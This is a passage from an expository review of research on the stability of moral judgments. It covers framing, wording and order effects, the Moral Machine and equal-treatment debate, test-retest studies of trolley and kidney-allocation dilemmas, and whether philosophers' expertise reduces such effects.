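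Another, simpler reason may be that respondents start from the number they are shown and don't adjust it enough. Suppose the direct killing saves 100 and respondents have to fill in the number for the indirect killing. Only an answer below five implies that the indirect killing to save five is better, and a respondent who starts from 100 and adjusts downward is unlikely to go that low. Slovic reports that people price bets in much the same way, starting from the amount they could win and adjusting imprecisely.

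The pattern also appears outside questions about killing, in judgments of medical treatments. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked 500 people in three studies to compare a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. People put effectiveness first more often in matching than in choices or ratings, and more often when they saw the treatments together than one after the other.

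### "Wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy"

O'Hara and colleagues tested a smaller change in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, keeping the task the same but varying the moral word. They gave 740 American adults 15 short stories, each followed by a statement such as "turning the train was wrong", and asked them to rate their agreement from 1 to 9. Each person saw the same one of four adjectives in every statement, and half saw it with "morally" in front.

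The choice of adjective accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in people's overall ratings. The average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy", a difference of about a third of a point at most. The order of the cases mattered more. In the three trolley cases, the average disapproval was 3.73 when Switch came first and 4.90 when it came last, a gap more than three times as large as the largest one between adjectives.

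The adjective made a reliable difference in only two of the six groups of stories, those about victimless offences and those about disgusting behaviour. People rated victimless offences 5.60 for "blameworthy" and between 6.17 and 6.31 for the other three words. Changing the word did not move the average across the midpoint in either group, so a switch from "wrong" to "blameworthy" made people's disapproval milder but did not turn it into approval.

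The one exception to this pattern came when Switch was presented first and the word was plain "blameworthy". People then rated Footbridge only slightly worse than Switch, 3.98 compared with 3.30. With "wrong", the ratings were 5.53 and 2.98. People might think that pushing the man is wrong but that someone who does it to save five lives doesn't deserve much blame. However, the small gap could easily be chance, because fewer than 40 people were in this condition and the gap was as large as usual with "morally blameworthy".

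In *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) asked 115 people how strongly they believed that the direct and indirect killings were forbidden, permissible or required. Matching again gave different results from choices and ratings, whichever word the question used. The researchers think that matching makes people reflect more, and that this reflection made their judgements more utilitarian. Scale compatibility would predict the same result without any extra reflection.

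### Adding an option for equal treatment

A questionnaire can also influence the result through the answers it allows. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the main study on the Moral Machine website, which collected 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they found preferable. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

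The researchers estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other factors. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, or roughly 75% against 25%. Visitors also strongly favoured humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for women, fit people and people of high status were weaker.

These visitors had no option to say that a car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered, using American and British samples chosen to resemble each country's population. One group had to decide, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save the women, while 97.9% of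 the second group chose equal treatment.

These two results are compatible. A person who thinks sex should make no difference still has to pick an option, and a slight preference, or an old convention about women and children, may decide the choice. If nearly everyone has the same slight preference, a large majority will pick the same option. The Bradley-Terry model, which the kidney study used to turn choices into scores, would convert 87.7% into a score gap of almost 2. That is close to the penalty the kidney respondents gave heavy drinkers, even though hardly anyone wanted a car to act on this preference.

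Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accept that the method of measurement can affect the results, but defend their own method. Every scenario varied at least two factors, so visitors who thought age should not count could have decided based on another factor. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the averages.

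They also object that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, which is a form of valence framing. An equally accurate third option would have had the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had run a second study in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In that study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% for sex, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status, but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

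Awad and colleagues also collected slider responses on their website. After 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for sex and fitness was equality. The same was true of social status, although visitors' choices between accidents had favoured high-status victims. But visitors still strongly favoured sparing the young when they used the sliders, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents had wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

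Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own earlier choices. People who adjust from a starting point often stop too soon, which would make the sliders match the choices too closely. Awad and colleagues found similar results when they counted only the sliders that people had moved, but those had started from the same estimates.

For sex, fitness and social status, people mostly choose equality when they can, regardless of the method used. Whether they do so for age is unresolved. A person may want cars to treat everyone equally as a general policy but still save a particular child over a particular elderly man shown on the screen. An equal-treatment option would record that policy preference. It differs from the "undecided" option in some models of preference, which is for people who can't settle on an answer.

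### Is there a value before the question?

Awad and colleagues consider two explanations for the disagreement. The methods may measure different aspects of a single, stable set of preferences, or people's preferences may be fragmented and not yet settled. Psychologists have debated these possibilities for decades.

In *The Construction of Preference*, a book that shares its title with Slovic's article, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people often construct a preference while answering a question, rather than reporting one they already had. Slovic illustrates the idea with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

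On this theory, people facing a complex or unfamiliar decision work out an answer instead of recalling one. They use whatever method the task makes easy, such as adjusting a number already in view or relying on the feature that seems most important. Their answers aren't random, because the same task tends to prompt the same method. But a different task prompts a different method, and there may be no underlying ranking behind the answers to either task. Landy and colleagues conclude that moral judgements are at least sometimes constructed this way.

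The rival theory is that people do have a stable value, and that each task distorts it by giving some features too much weight and others too little. A simple version looks like this:

judged rightness = (task's weight on lives × benefit) − (task's weight on manner × brutality)

Suppose, for illustration, that a direct killing saves 100 people and an indirect one saves five. Someone feels the benefit of the direct killing as 2 and its brutality as 3, and the benefit of the indirect killing as 0.7 and its brutality as 1. If a choice gives benefit and brutality a weight of 1 each, subtracting brutality from benefit gives −1 for the direct killing and −0.3 for the indirect one, so the indirect killing looks better. If matching doubles the weight on benefit, the scores become 1 and 0.4, and the direct killing looks better, even though the person's feelings about benefit and brutality have not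 changed.

A good fit to this formula would not prove the rival theory, since people who construct their preferences might also combine features this way. The theories disagree about whether each person has a correct set of weights that exists independently of any task and that the tasks distort. If so, a researcher can try to measure the distortion and remove it, but otherwise there is no real answer to recover.

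Consistent answers to the same question can't show whether people already held a preference or constructed it when asked. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a response to Simonson, points out that stable preferences are compatible with construction. Someone who builds an answer from the same materials in the same way each time will keep reaching the same answer.

A better test would be whether people's answers in one task predict their answers in another. Suppose Anna and Ben both do the matching task. Anna writes that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five, and Ben writes 80. Taken literally, both answers imply that a direct killing that saves 100 people is better than the indirect killing that saves five. But if results from other stories show that matching understates people's numbers by a factor of three,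 the corrected figures are 60 for Anna and 240 for Ben. We would then expect Anna to choose the direct killing and Ben the indirect one. If corrections like this predicted most people's choices in new stories, that would be good evidence of a stable value. If people's matching answers didn't help predict their choices, construction would be the better explanation.

Barak-Corren and Bazerman's results could be tested in the same way. The split between people who would act in both cases and people who would act in neither looks like construction, as if each person had adopted a principle to escape a contradiction, but a stable value could also produce it. Seeing the cases together may make everyone ignore whether the death is a means or a side effect. People would then act in both cases if they care more about saving lives than about not doing harm, and in neither if they care less. If so,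 their earlier answers to unrelated cases should predict which they choose.

There is some evidence for stable individual differences. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) examines attraction effects, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse alternative to it is added. Differences in how individuals rank the options' features partly explained why the effect varied in ethical decisions. Simon (2008), however, concluded from decision-making experiments that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, and that these preferences do not constrain their later decisions.

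*The Synthesis of Preference*, another contribution to the debate over Simonson's paper, warns that laboratory experiments may exaggerate preference construction because they rarely check whether an effect persists over time or through repeated choices. If a person's answers return to the same point whenever a task's influence wears off, that point could plausibly be a stable value. Testing this would require the same people to do each task several times. In Landy and colleagues' two-session experiment, students did each task in only one session, so when a student changed sides on a story, we can't tell whether the task or the two weeks between sessions caused the change.

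## Do people give the same answer when asked again?

Researchers measure the effect of time alone by asking the same people the same question again. A common statistic is the test-retest correlation, the correlation between people's scores on the two occasions. It is 1 if everyone's relative position is preserved, and about 0 if the first scores do not help predict the second.

*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017) surveyed 122 adults twice, at least eight days apart. They read five sacrificial dilemmas and answered yes or no to whether the act was appropriate. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, which the researchers considered highly consistent. In two further samples, of 130 and 327 people, the researchers compared 32 judgements across eight contexts known to affect how readily people accept such sacrifices, and again emphasised that individual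 differences held up well. These results are compatible with large framing effects. If a new context makes everybody more willing to sacrifice one person, the most willing people will still be the most willing, and the correlation will stay high.

### The same dilemmas a week later

In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) reports a larger study from a project with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Participants, nearly all British, read six dilemmas online and again six to eight days later. In each dilemma, someone could cause one death so that five people would live. Participants rated whether the person should do it, from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise.

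Of the 461 people who started, 288 completed two sessions and passed the attention checks. The correlation between their two ratings of a dilemma was 0.66 on average. About 49% of ratings changed, typically by almost two points. In 14% of cases people changed sides, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Another 6% of ratings moved to "neither" and 5% moved away from it.

The changes of side were not just small movements around the midpoint. They averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale.

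The next table gives Rehren's figures for the 241 people who went on to complete a third session. It compares their first two sessions.

| Dilemma | Proposed act | Correlation | Changed rating | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make a noise that draws a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 17% |
| Gas | Divert poisonous gas into a room with one worker | 0.58 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | Push a man in front of a railway car | 0.74 | 44% | 11% |
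| Transplant | Kill a patient during surgery for his organs | 0.66 | 28% | 6% |
| Expedition | Cut one hostage's throat so that the others can escape | 0.64 | 55% | 17% |
| Baby | Smother one's own baby so that soldiers don't find the group | 0.74 | 52% | 11% |

The correlation between people's first and second ratings doesn't show how many of them changed their verdicts. Suppose three people rate an act 1, 2 and 3 on a seven-point scale one week and 5, 6 and 7 the next. The correlation is 1, although all three have reversed their verdicts. If their ratings instead go from 5, 6 and 7 to 7, 6 and 5, the correlation is −1, although nobody has changed sides. The correlation measures how well people keep their positions relative to each other, which a psychologist comparing personalities needs to know, but someone who wants to act on a person's verdict needs to know how often it changes.

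The correlation is lower for Transplant than for Footbridge, yet only about half as many people changed sides. This is probably because most people firmly opposed killing the patient. When nearly everyone gives the same rating, there is so little variation between people that a few small changes are enough to lower the correlation.

For a similar reason, the match between the two studies' figures of 0.66 is partly a coincidence. The 2017 figure is based on averages over five dilemmas, which cancel out some of the random variation, while Rehren's is an average of correlations for single dilemmas. But the 2017 study also used yes-or-no answers, which record less detail than a seven-point scale.

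Most of the instability was spread across many people rather than concentrated in an erratic few. The rates in the table imply that if everyone had been equally likely to change sides, about 41% would not have changed on any of the six dilemmas. The actual share was 46%. So a psychologist who uses one dilemma to sort people into utilitarians and non-utilitarians would put about one person in seven into a different group a week later, and could not easily predict who.

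### Did people change their minds for reasons?

Changing an answer is not a flaw if the person thought the case over and found a better one. Rehren reasoned that such changes should usually last, and tested this in the third session, another week later. But people who had changed sides on a dilemma between the first two sessions had 7.6 times the odds of changing sides on it in the third, compared with people who had not.

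The size and direction of the shifts give a rough idea of how much of the change was lasting. Suppose that each rating is a fixed view plus a random error, and that the error is new every time. An unusually high rating in the second session then makes the first shift look like a rise and the next one look like a fall. If E is the variance of the error and L the variance of lasting changes between two sessions, the slope that relates neighbouring shifts is:

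slope = −E / (2E + L)

The slope would be −0.5 if no change lasted (L = 0) and 0 if every change did (E = 0). Rehren estimated it at −0.39. By the same formula, the share of the variation in shifts that comes from lasting change is 1 + 2 × slope, or 0.22 here. So about a fifth of the variation looks like lasting revision, and the rest looks like people varying around an unchanged view. The calculation assumes that errors are equally large in every session and unrelated to each other, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

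The participants' own accounts support this. In the third session, 46.5% said they had thought about the cases or discussed them outside the study, and 16% said this had changed their mind about at least one. The people who reported changing their mind this way made only about 19% of the changes of side. People often misjudge why they changed an answer, so this figure is also rough.

The researchers also tested whether reflective people changed more. Scores on a scale of actively open-minded thinking, which measures willingness to revise one's beliefs in response to evidence, predicted neither how far people's answers shifted nor whether they switched sides. Rehren points out that these results don't rule out reasoned revision. Someone could change their mind for a good reason in the second week and change it back for another in the third. But it would be odd if this were common, since most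 participants said they had not reconsidered.

### Weeks and years

Sacrificial dilemmas are meant to be hard, so Rehren expected answers to them to be less stable than answers to ordinary moral statements. To test this, he compared the stability of the dilemma answers with published results from two questionnaires. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For example, one statement says it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing.

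Answers to the dilemmas were about as stable as answers to moral questionnaires. Across several studies that repeated the questionnaires after about a month, correlations for the different moral topics ranged from 0.46 to 0.87. The correlation for the dilemmas, from Rehren's 241 participants, was 0.67, near the middle of that range. Some of the questionnaire figures may be for scores that combine several statements, which would tend to make the questionnaires look more stable.

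Rehren also reanalysed answers that Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith had collected from 127 people over several years. After two and a half years, the average correlation for single statements was between 0.68 and 0.73, depending on the topic, and 13 to 20% of answers changed sides. Over the following year, the correlations were 0.73 to 0.83, and 10 to 15% of answers changed sides.

These figures are very close to what the dilemmas produced in a week, which suggests that much of the instability is already there within a week and grows little afterwards. If moral views mostly drifted slowly, answers would be far less stable after two and a half years than after seven days. There is still some sign of slow change. The slope between neighbouring shifts was −0.32 for the questionnaire, which by the same rough calculation means that about a third of the variation was lasting, compared with a fifth for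 the dilemmas. But the questions and the people were different, and anyone who answers a survey three times over three and a half years may be unusually steady in other ways. A better comparison would put the same dilemmas to the same people after a week and again after a year.

### Close calls between kidney patients

Researchers can tell from two sessions whether a person's answer changed, but they need many repetitions to tell whether the person usually gives one answer and occasionally slips, or has no usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between two kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each session. In their larger study, six of the pairs appeared twice per session, sometimes with the patients' positions on the screen swapped. The analysis included the 52 of 82 recruits who gave at least half of the 600 answers.

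Three of the repeated pairs were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and could work 30 hours a week, while the second would gain 10 years, could not work and was morbidly obese. The other three pairs were close. In the closest, one patient would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the other would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work.

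On average, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for the easy pairs and 86 to 88% of the time for the close ones. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six.

Stability was almost bound to be high for the easy pairs, since over 99% of all answers favoured the same patient. The close pairs are more informative, because an even split can arise either from people disagreeing with each other or from individuals changing their answers. In the closest pair, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, and average stability over 20 presentations was 86%. It would have been about 60% if everyone had been choosing almost at random, since chance alone makes one answer somewhat more frequent. Most of the split therefore came from people who disagreed with each other fairly consistently, which the one-off survey behind the kidney-exchange algorithm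 could not have established.

Even someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time has a 24% chance (2 × 0.86 × 0.14) of giving different answers on two occasions. Averaged over people with different levels of stability, the chance for these close pairs is nearer 20%. In Rehren's study the rate was 14%, but participants could also answer "neither", and 11% of ratings moved to or from that answer. On that basis, the two kinds of question produced similar amounts of change.

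Boerstler and colleagues then examined what distinguished the unstable answers. The number of features on which the patients differed predicted stability poorly, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five, just as the close pairs did. How close the two patients were by the person's own standards predicted it better. To measure this, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature, then used those weights to score both patients and took the difference. For the close pairs, the correlation between this difference and stability was 0.43.

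People also took longer to give answers that departed from their usual choice. In the closest pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. In the other two close pairs, the differences were 1.4 and 3.3 seconds.

### Does the person's rule change too?

When a person answers a close case differently the second time, they may have changed how much weight they give to age, waiting time and other factors, or they may be weighing them exactly as before. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both possibilities in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They recruited 1,410 people online for up to five sessions, held about 45 hours apart on average, with 60 choices about kidney allocation in each. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. People who come back that often are probably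 more diligent than those who drop out, so answers may change more in the wider public.

Each patient had eight features, and every session included six pairs of patients twice. In one pair, one patient would gain five more years of life and the other was better on every other feature. In another, one patient had three dependents and a healthier weight, while the other didn't drink and had no criminal record. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when more features conflicted.

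The researchers averaged each person's response stability over the six pairs, so a person with scores of 100, 100, 87.5, 75, 75 and 62.5 would average 83.3%. Low scores need careful interpretation because a person who answers by tossing a coin will score about 66% on average over six presentations and 62% over ten, not 50%.

Model stability compares the rules that seem to lie behind the answers. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, so that someone with five sessions had five models. They then used two of the models to predict the person's choices in 10,000 random pairs and counted how often the predictions agreed. Since two models will sometimes agree by luck, they corrected for chance:

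model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each predict the patient on the left half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Stability is 1 when the predictions are identical and 0 when the models agree only as often as expected by chance.

A low value can occur even when the person's rule stays the same, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule precisely. Boerstler and colleagues showed this with a simulated chooser that applied one fixed set of rules without error. Models fitted to its separate sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, compared with 79.6% for real people in the same study. So more than half of the apparent disagreement between a person's sessions could arise even if the person applied the same rule every time.

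Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people seemed to agree with themselves only about six points more than with strangers. This comparison makes people look less consistent than they are, because the researchers compared strangers using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which are more precise than models fitted to a single session.

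In Keswani and colleagues' data, model stability fell slightly as the time between two sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. This is some evidence of real change, because errors from fitting a model to few answers should not depend on the time between sessions.

The researchers then split participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
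|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer over time |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Relied on more features at first, and on fewer over time |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept relying on many features |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept relying on many features, with changing weights |

The last column is based on entropy, which is low when a few features largely determine the choices. Entropy is 0 if one feature determines every choice and about 2.1 if all eight count equally. In the two groups with more stable answers, entropy fell modestly over the sessions.

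The group that was less stable on both measures is harder to interpret. A model fitted to careless answers will spread its weights over many features by chance, and differently each time, so careless people would look like people who consider many features and keep changing their priorities. The measure of model stability used for the grouping also adds up scores from consecutive sessions instead of averaging them, so some people may have been put in a less stable group only because they attended just three sessions.

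### What the changes do to predictions

Keswani and colleagues also tested how well models trained on some of a person's choices predicted the rest. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was less stable on both measures than for the group that was more stable on both. The difference was five points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everybody's choices together, but it made more errors than the small networks in every group.

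This gap is unsurprising, because even a perfect model of someone's usual answers will be wrong whenever the person departs from them. People whose choices fit no steady pattern are also hard to predict almost by definition, and the researchers had formed the groups using models of those same choices.

A model trained on the first session made more errors as time passed, which is better evidence of real change. If people only varied around a fixed rule, the model would have predicted the last session as well as the second. The regression implies that errors rose by about four points for the least stable group, and about two for the most stable, from the first ten choices after the training session to the last ten. Models trained on later sessions gave mixed results. People's rules therefore seem to drift over a little more than a week, but by much less than the 16-point gap between the groups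 might suggest.

### Why the answers change

Online volunteers who make hundreds of choices about imaginary patients may stop paying attention. Inattention may explain part of the instability in Keswani and colleagues' least stable group, who answered faster than the people whose answers varied but whose models were steady. There is little sign of it in Boerstler and colleagues' data. A window asked people to confirm each answer, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so misclicks were rare. Excluding answers that took under nine seconds barely changed average stability, from 93.1% to 92.1%. The unusual answers to close pairs were also slow, whereas careless answers should be quick.

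Slow answers fit better with the explanation that the choice is difficult, which also has the strongest evidence. Both kidney studies found that people changed their answers more often when their estimated scores for the two patients were close. The method could produce part of this link, because when someone answers haphazardly, an ordinary model fitted to their answers has small weights, which makes every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues guarded against this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and the link remained.

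Difficulty explains which cases people change their answers on, but not why they choose one answer one day and a different one another day. The cause may be tiredness, mood or whichever feature they happen to read first. The change may also mean little, since, as Boerstler and colleagues note, someone who thinks two patients have equally good claims can pick either without being inconsistent. This makes it harder to learn a person's values, because close cases also reveal the most about how the person trades one feature against another. People answer easy cases consistently because almost any reasonable set of weights would produce the same answer.

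Practice also seems to matter. In Rehren's study, answers were more stable between the second and third sessions (a correlation of 0.74) than between the first and second (0.67). Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They suggest that people may have worked out what they care about, in which case their later answers deserve more weight, or may have grown tired and stopped reading the rest of the screen.

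After the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The mismatch between these ratings and the fitted models was largest for people with stable answers, though the evidence for a difference between the groups was weak. These people named more features as important than they seemed to use, which makes it harder to assume that they had worked out what they cared about. Someone who looks only at the number of dependents will give the same answer every time, even if they believe that waiting time and years of life should count too.

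## Do expertise and reflection make the answers steadier?

Most of the studies so far tested people with no training in philosophy. Philosophers who rely on thought experiments can object that framing effects among laypeople do not undermine philosophers' judgements, because trained philosophers know the cases well and can set irrelevant details aside. This objection is called the expertise defence.

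As Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions*, the defence depends on the factual claims that philosophers' judgements differ from other people's and are less likely to be influenced by irrelevant features. Researchers can test both claims by giving philosophers the same cases as other people. The results also matter for learning what people value, because if training or careful thought made answers steadier, it might be worth asking trained people or giving everyone more time.

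### Order effects among philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs of cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Some pairs contrasted killing as a means with killing as a side effect, as Footbridge and Switch do. Others contrasted acts with omissions, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. The rest concerned moral luck, where the same conduct, such as drunk driving, is harmless in one case and fatal in the other.

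Order effects were about the same size in all three groups. Among philosophers who saw a case like Footbridge first, 73% gave it and Switch the same rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first (Schwitzgebel, 2015).

At the end, the researchers asked whether using someone's death as a means of saving several people is better than, worse than or the same as causing a death as a side effect. Answering "worse" amounts to endorsing the doctrine of double effect. Most philosophers know this doctrine well, but *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen the pushing case first.

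The shift was larger when the order of a moral-luck pair pushed in the same direction. When both orders encouraged philosophers to distinguish between the paired cases, 70% supported the doctrine, compared with 28% when both encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Among people with a philosophy PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Schwitzgebel's explanation is that many philosophers judge the cases first, influenced by the order in which they see them, and then choose a principle that justifies their answers. Non-philosophers' views on double effect did not shift with order, perhaps because they didn't connect the abstract question with the earlier stories. If so, training made the philosophers' principles less steady by showing them which principle their answers implied. But order did change non-philosophers' views on whether acts are worse than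 omissions, while philosophers' views on that question stayed the same.

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that people in order experiments may learn something from the first case. Schwitzgebel replies that reading two short stories is unlikely to have given experts a good reason for a different verdict. Both groups had also seen all the cases before they answered the question about double effect, so they had the same information.

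A commenter on Schwitzgebel's reply objected that philosophers rarely consider several cases in quick succession without a question to guide them. The order of cases may still have influenced real philosophy. Mike Otsuka suggests that other philosophers accept turning the trolley in Loop partly because Thomson introduced it alongside Switch. But Schwitzgebel says he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and saw no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the conclusions.

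### Experts with settled views

Peter Singer has written for more than forty years about whether someone who would save a drowning child must also help the distant poor. If a stranger asked him about it at a conference, he would remember his answer rather than work one out. The philosopher Regina Rini uses this example to explain why the 2012 results puzzled her. Order shouldn't affect what people remember of their own views, so the philosophers who shifted may have had no settled view to remember. She thinks this would be harmless unless they also claim that their judgements about such cases are reliable.

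Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this as part of their experiment in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). The other case was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path.

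Switch averaged a rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. Ratings of Push and Drop changed by half a point or less. As a result, 24% of people rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first.

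About 77% of the philosophers said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% claimed a stable opinion on them and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups gave reliably steadier answers than other philosophers. Among the 99 ethics specialists in this analysis, the share who rated the two cases the same rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, because the group was small and the researchers made many such comparisons.

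Order may have affected philosophers as a whole somewhat less than other academics. Combining these figures gives a rise of roughly 14 percentage points for all philosophers, while the overall results imply a rise of about 27 points for everyone else. That difference is not statistically significant, and it does not appear in the ratings of Switch. Even if it is real, philosophical training only halved the order effect.

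The same people also answered versions of the disease problem. In the first version they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths, and 32% chose it when the options described lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. These gaps correspond to an effect size (d) of about 1.1 for philosophers and 1.0 for the others, almost as large as in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment. Philosophers who knew about framing effects, including those who claimed to be experts on them, were no less susceptible.

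The second problem always used the opposite wording from the first, and people's answers to it moved towards the answers that the first wording favoured. This shift can't be explained by people reading "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", because they should read it that way whenever they see it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman add that experts presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact, so their framing effects should have been smaller if that reading were the cause. The "at least" reading could still explain part of the framing effect.

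The order effect on principles did not reappear in the new study. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. However, only 66 philosophers both took part under conditions close to those of 2012 and did not already know of such research, too few to rule out an effect of the original size. The study also had no moral-luck cases, so it did not retest the largest shift, from 70% to 28%. The evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

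Rini was not convinced that the questions about stability had identified the right people. Few professionals want to call their own opinions unstable, so some who waver may have said their views were settled. She would prefer to test philosophers who rely on particular judgements in their own work and consider those judgements reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the order of the cases would sway Thomson, who spent years on the trolley problem, but they have found no evidence of a level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

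Order effects also don't mean that philosophers' answers are arbitrary. The *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an online discussion of moral dilemmas, describes data from 273 people with a master's degree or PhD in philosophy. Self-described consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, endorsed sacrificing one person more often than those who favoured theories based on duty or virtue.

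### "You", "Jim" and other frames

Tobia and colleagues tested whether philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. In their first case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but he will free the others if a visiting botanist kills one of them. The botanist was "you" for half of the participants and "Jim" for the other half. The second case was Switch, with "you" or "John" at the switch. The undergraduates' figures for Switch come from the earlier study by Nadelhoffer and Feltz.

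| Judgement | Group | "You" | "Jim" or "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory to shoot one captive | 40 undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Obligatory to shoot one captive | 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to throw the switch | Undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| Permissible to throw the switch | 49 philosophers | 89% | 64% |

The undergraduates were more willing to endorse the act when someone else would do it, while the philosophers were more willing when they would do it themselves. On these figures, philosophers' judgements differ from other people's but are just as sensitive to who performs the act.

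The change may be morally relevant, as Demaree-Cotton's doubts about Nadelhoffer and Feltz's result suggest. Tobia and colleagues consider the possibility that philosophers trust their own motives more than Jim's. They reply that anyone who defends the philosophers this way must show both that philosophers believe this about themselves and that they are right. That is a fair demand of someone who claims that philosophers are experts. Someone who only wants to know what the answers reveal about people's values doesn't need the belief to be correct, because even a mistaken belief about Jim's motives would mean that people had judged two different situations.

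The result may not be real. Only about 30 philosophers saw each version of the captives case, so the 27-point gap is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 7 to 47 points. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, repeated the comparison in a large online experiment and found no significant effect in either moral philosophers or laypeople. They conclude that there is probably no effect, and mention another failed replication.

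A related study reported that the smell of a cleaning product also changed philosophers' judgements. That result calls for even more caution because it is an example of priming, in which a barely noticed cue is supposed to alter a judgement. Knobe (2025) distinguishes priming from framing in the title of his post, *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*.

Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of frame. In one story, a man could make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but a fisherman would be killed as a result. Participants rated whether he should make the noise, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, depending on the frame. Another story was like the disease problem. The other three tested the change of perspective, the grouping of costs and the addition of a decoy, an extra option meant to make another one look better.

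Framing influenced both groups across the five stories. The effect was somewhat larger among laypeople, but not reliably so. The disease-type story produced the largest effect and was the only one that clearly influenced the philosophers. Laypeople also responded to the wording of the shark story. Horvath and Wiegmann regard the shark result as a real advantage for the philosophers, but one of them acknowledged in a reply to a reader that this difference would not survive a correction for testing five frames. The philosophers' advantage in the disease-type story would survive it.

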